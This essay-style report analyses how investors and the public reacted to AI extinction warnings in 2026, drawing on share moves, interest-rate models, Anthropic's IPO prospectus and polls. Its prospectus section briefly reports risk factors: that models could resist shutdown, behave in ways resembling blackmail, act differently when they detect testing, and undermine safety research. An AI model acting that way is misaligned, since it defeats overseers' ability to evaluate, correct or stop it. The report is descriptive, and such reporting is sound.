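|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 10 September | Analysts say investors aren't worried |
| 12 September (Saturday) | Dario Amodei calls for slower development; Altman and Musk agree |
| 14 September (Monday) | Chip shares fall sharply |
| 28 September | Reuters reports the warning in Anthropic's draft prospectus |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes the prospectus |
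| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |

### Two days after the resignation

In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Axios asked analysts whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma of S&P said "No", and added that whether a company will end civilisation doesn't really come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue growth. He thought a company about to list its shares wants this sort of attention.

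The article also gives a reason the warnings might be good for business. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves.

That reasoning works for hacking but not for extinction. A bank that fears hackers using AI may well pay for an AI system that finds the vulnerabilities in its software first, but it can't buy protection from a superintelligence that its own supplier has lost control of. A government that believed in that danger would also be more likely to ban the product than to buy more of it. Investors who like the argument are probably picturing a powerful AI that still does what its owners want.

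Others worried about losing money. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about ordinary failures, like the faulty update that cost the security firm CrowdStrike a sizable share of its market value.

### Amodei's essay and the Monday after it

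In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Moran (2026) quotes his main reason in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

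According to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, Amodei also wrote in the essay that within six to 12 months AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. We will know by September 2027 whether anything like that has happened, but he wrote only that it could, so its absence would not clearly disprove his claim.

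Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the prices at the close of trading on Monday:

| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Corning, Teradyne and Coherent (hardware suppliers) | Down at least 12% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Down 5.9% |
| Nasdaq composite | Down 0.6% |
| S&P 500 | Down 0.5% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Up 2% or more |
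| CrowdStrike | Up 14% |

Investors' trades look much more like a bet that companies will spend less on equipment than a sudden fear that everyone will die. Such a fear would not easily explain why they paid more for Microsoft. Chip makers depend on new orders, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta place those orders and would still be very profitable if they placed fewer. Software companies also did well. Investors had worried all year that AI would make their products obsolete, and a slowdown would give those companies more time.

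The jump in security shares suggests that investors believe AI is very capable, at least at hacking, since CrowdStrike's customers pay it to reduce that danger. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the investment analytics firm Reflexivity, treated the warnings as evidence of AI's capabilities. He asked what had really happened, and supposed it was "something big enough to spook Dario, Sam and Elon into rare agreement". However, Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei's essay, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent warnings would have been. Sette still saw any fall in AI shares as a chance to buy, because he didn't expect much of a slowdown while China was in the race.

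Michael Burry, famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 financial crisis, thought the warnings were "hype and puffery" that covered for slowing growth. Later figures give some support to his claim of slowing growth at OpenAI, but not much at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was 47% higher than in the previous quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November. That was barely above its level two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

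### Why share prices can't settle it

The events of 14 September are a single case, and the market moves changed during the day. Meta was down more than 1.4% in early trading but finished at least 2% up, so any conclusion drawn from its shares that morning would have had to be reversed by the evening. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026), another version of the Reuters report in The Straits Times, has the chip index down 5.1% instead of 6%.

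Other news may also have contributed to Monday's fall. Oil cost about $106 a barrel after the closure of a Saudi pipeline, and traders put the odds of an American interest-rate rise that Wednesday above 90%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, but Altman had just ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of the extinction warnings. Some investors may have been taking profits. The chip index was still 84% higher than a year before, and Monday's fall erased only about an eighth of the year's gain.

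Nobody could collect on a correct bet that the world will end. Suppose an investor expects $100 of bonds to become $105 in a year and $100 of AI shares to become $120. She then learns of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone first. The expected values fall to $94.50 and $108, but the shares are still better by the same ratio, because both investments are worthless if everyone is dead. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's stock and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

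High share prices after the warnings don't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. An investor who fully believed Hubinger's warning could still keep all her AI shares, because investors can make or lose money only on the side effects of the fear, such as new laws or cancelled chip orders. Those side effects seem to be what moved prices.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Someone who expects to die soon has no reason to swap shares for bonds, but she does have a reason to save less and spend more. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish based a test on this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of an online post of January 2023. Their argument runs:

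1. People who think AI may soon kill everyone have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and enjoy the money now.
2. People who think AI will soon make everyone rich also have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (interest after inflation) go up.
4. So if markets expected either outcome soon, long-term real interest rates would be high.

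In early 2023 those rates were low, and the three economists concluded that markets didn't expect either outcome within about 30 years. The standard model behind this is roughly:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI were about to raise growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 11%.

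Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out at about 1% a year, so if everyone believed him, the real interest rate would rise only from 3% to 4%. Real rates can move that much for ordinary reasons. The method could probably detect a widespread belief in explosive economic growth, but it would easily miss a widespread belief in a 10% chance of extinction. Either belief would raise rates, so high rates also wouldn't show which one people held.

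The proposal partly solves the problem of the missing payoff, because a person who borrows and spends benefits before the world ends. Critics doubt that enough people could do this to affect the market. Banks won't lend most people much against income they expect in the distant future, and a pension fund can't spend its members' savings because its manager fears extinction. A trader could bet that interest rates will rise once other people become worried, but she would have to keep paying for that bet until they did. Some people who fear AI might even save more, for example if they expect to lose their jobs to it.

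The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, this would mean that investors had become less hopeful about growth or now thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Either would be an odd response to better AI, so bond yields may mostly reflect other things.

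On 14 September 2026 the yield on ten-year American government bonds rose above 5%. That yield includes expected inflation, and fuel prices were soaring, so the rise does not show that investors feared extinction. By the economists' reasoning, a credible plan to slow AI should have lowered real interest rates, because it would have made both riches and extinction less likely in the near future.

### What Anthropic told prospective investors

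American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, included a spoof prospectus that gave "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

The real prospectus was fairly similar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the filing describes concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or give it a lot of autonomy. The Los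 Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) went further than the filing, saying Anthropic had disclosed that its technology "poses" existential risks.

Other warnings in the document are more specific:

- Models could "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".
- They may realise that Anthropic is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety.
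- They do a growing share of Anthropic's own research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- A catastrophe might be too expensive for any insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the draft gave no figure for safety spending. Earlier in September, Anthropic had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

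Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, and 93 of them, or 28%, are about risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June, devoted about 38 of its filing's 277 pages, or 14%, to risks. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Courts mostly tolerate vague boasts in advertising, but investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about something important or misleads them by leaving something important out. The company may be liable even if the mistake was honest. The State of AI argues that this legal risk gives the warning more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones, which had little downside for the company and helped its brand.

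I think this is only half right, because the liability is lopsided.

Investors who lose money may sue a company for leaving out a danger, but hardly anyone sues over a listed danger that never came about. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Once Anthropic's own researchers had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, leaving out that risk would have been reckless, whatever the executives believed. The warning was almost as likely if they didn't believe it as if they did, so it is weak evidence of what they believed.

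Thezvi, by contrast, complains that the prospectus plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. If he is right, Anthropic sounded calmer when it was selling shares than its chief executive does in his essays. We would expect the reverse if the company thought fear of extinction attracted investors, though lawyers tone down most documents.

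### How the shares have done

The warning didn't stop people from buying. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, raising a record $81.3 billion. At that price, the company was valued at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others, less than the $2 trillion people had discussed in early October.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price |
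|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

Most of these prices come from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path* (2026), and the last comes from *Anthropic Aktie*. The shares rose on their first day even as American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

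Between the low on 25 November and the close on 3 December, the price rose by almost two-thirds. Estimates of the risk to humanity are unlikely to have changed much in those eight days. A general recovery in AI shares and the prospect of purchases by index funds are more likely explanations.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. By the end of the month he had said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, a brief stock-market summary, classed this news as neutral, and the shares rose about 16% on 30 November. Investors seem to mind a short delay at one company much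 less than chip investors minded the idea of an industry-wide slowdown, though the wider recovery makes it hard to be sure.

### What the public believes

The share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov polling reported by New Humanist. In 2024, YouGov found that 39% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race.

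These figures don't form a trend, because respondents in the two countries answered different questions. The British respondents ranked causes, so someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still put AI in the top three. "Concerned" can also mean anything from mild unease to dread. The wording was different again in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, a much broader fear than extinction.

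All of these polls are too old to show what people concluded from the warnings of September 2026. Coxon's thread had an enormous audience, but the number of views doesn't show what readers thought of it. To measure its effect, a pollster would need to repeat one of the earlier questions in the same words. Even then, the thread might not explain the whole change, since the public had already grown more alarmed after the Hugging Face attack in July, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard.

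The polls also don't measure what people think AI can do, so they can't show whether frightened people are more impressed by it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment comes closer to showing this. Its headlines about extinction made AI seem slightly more able to cause a catastrophe, though not necessarily better at useful work.

A more direct experiment would show some people an insider's warning and others an article on a neutral subject, then ask both groups which tasks they think AI can do today and how likely they think extinction is. If the warning raised people's opinion of AI's abilities but left their estimate of extinction unchanged, that would be good evidence that the public takes such warnings mainly as information about how powerful the technology is.
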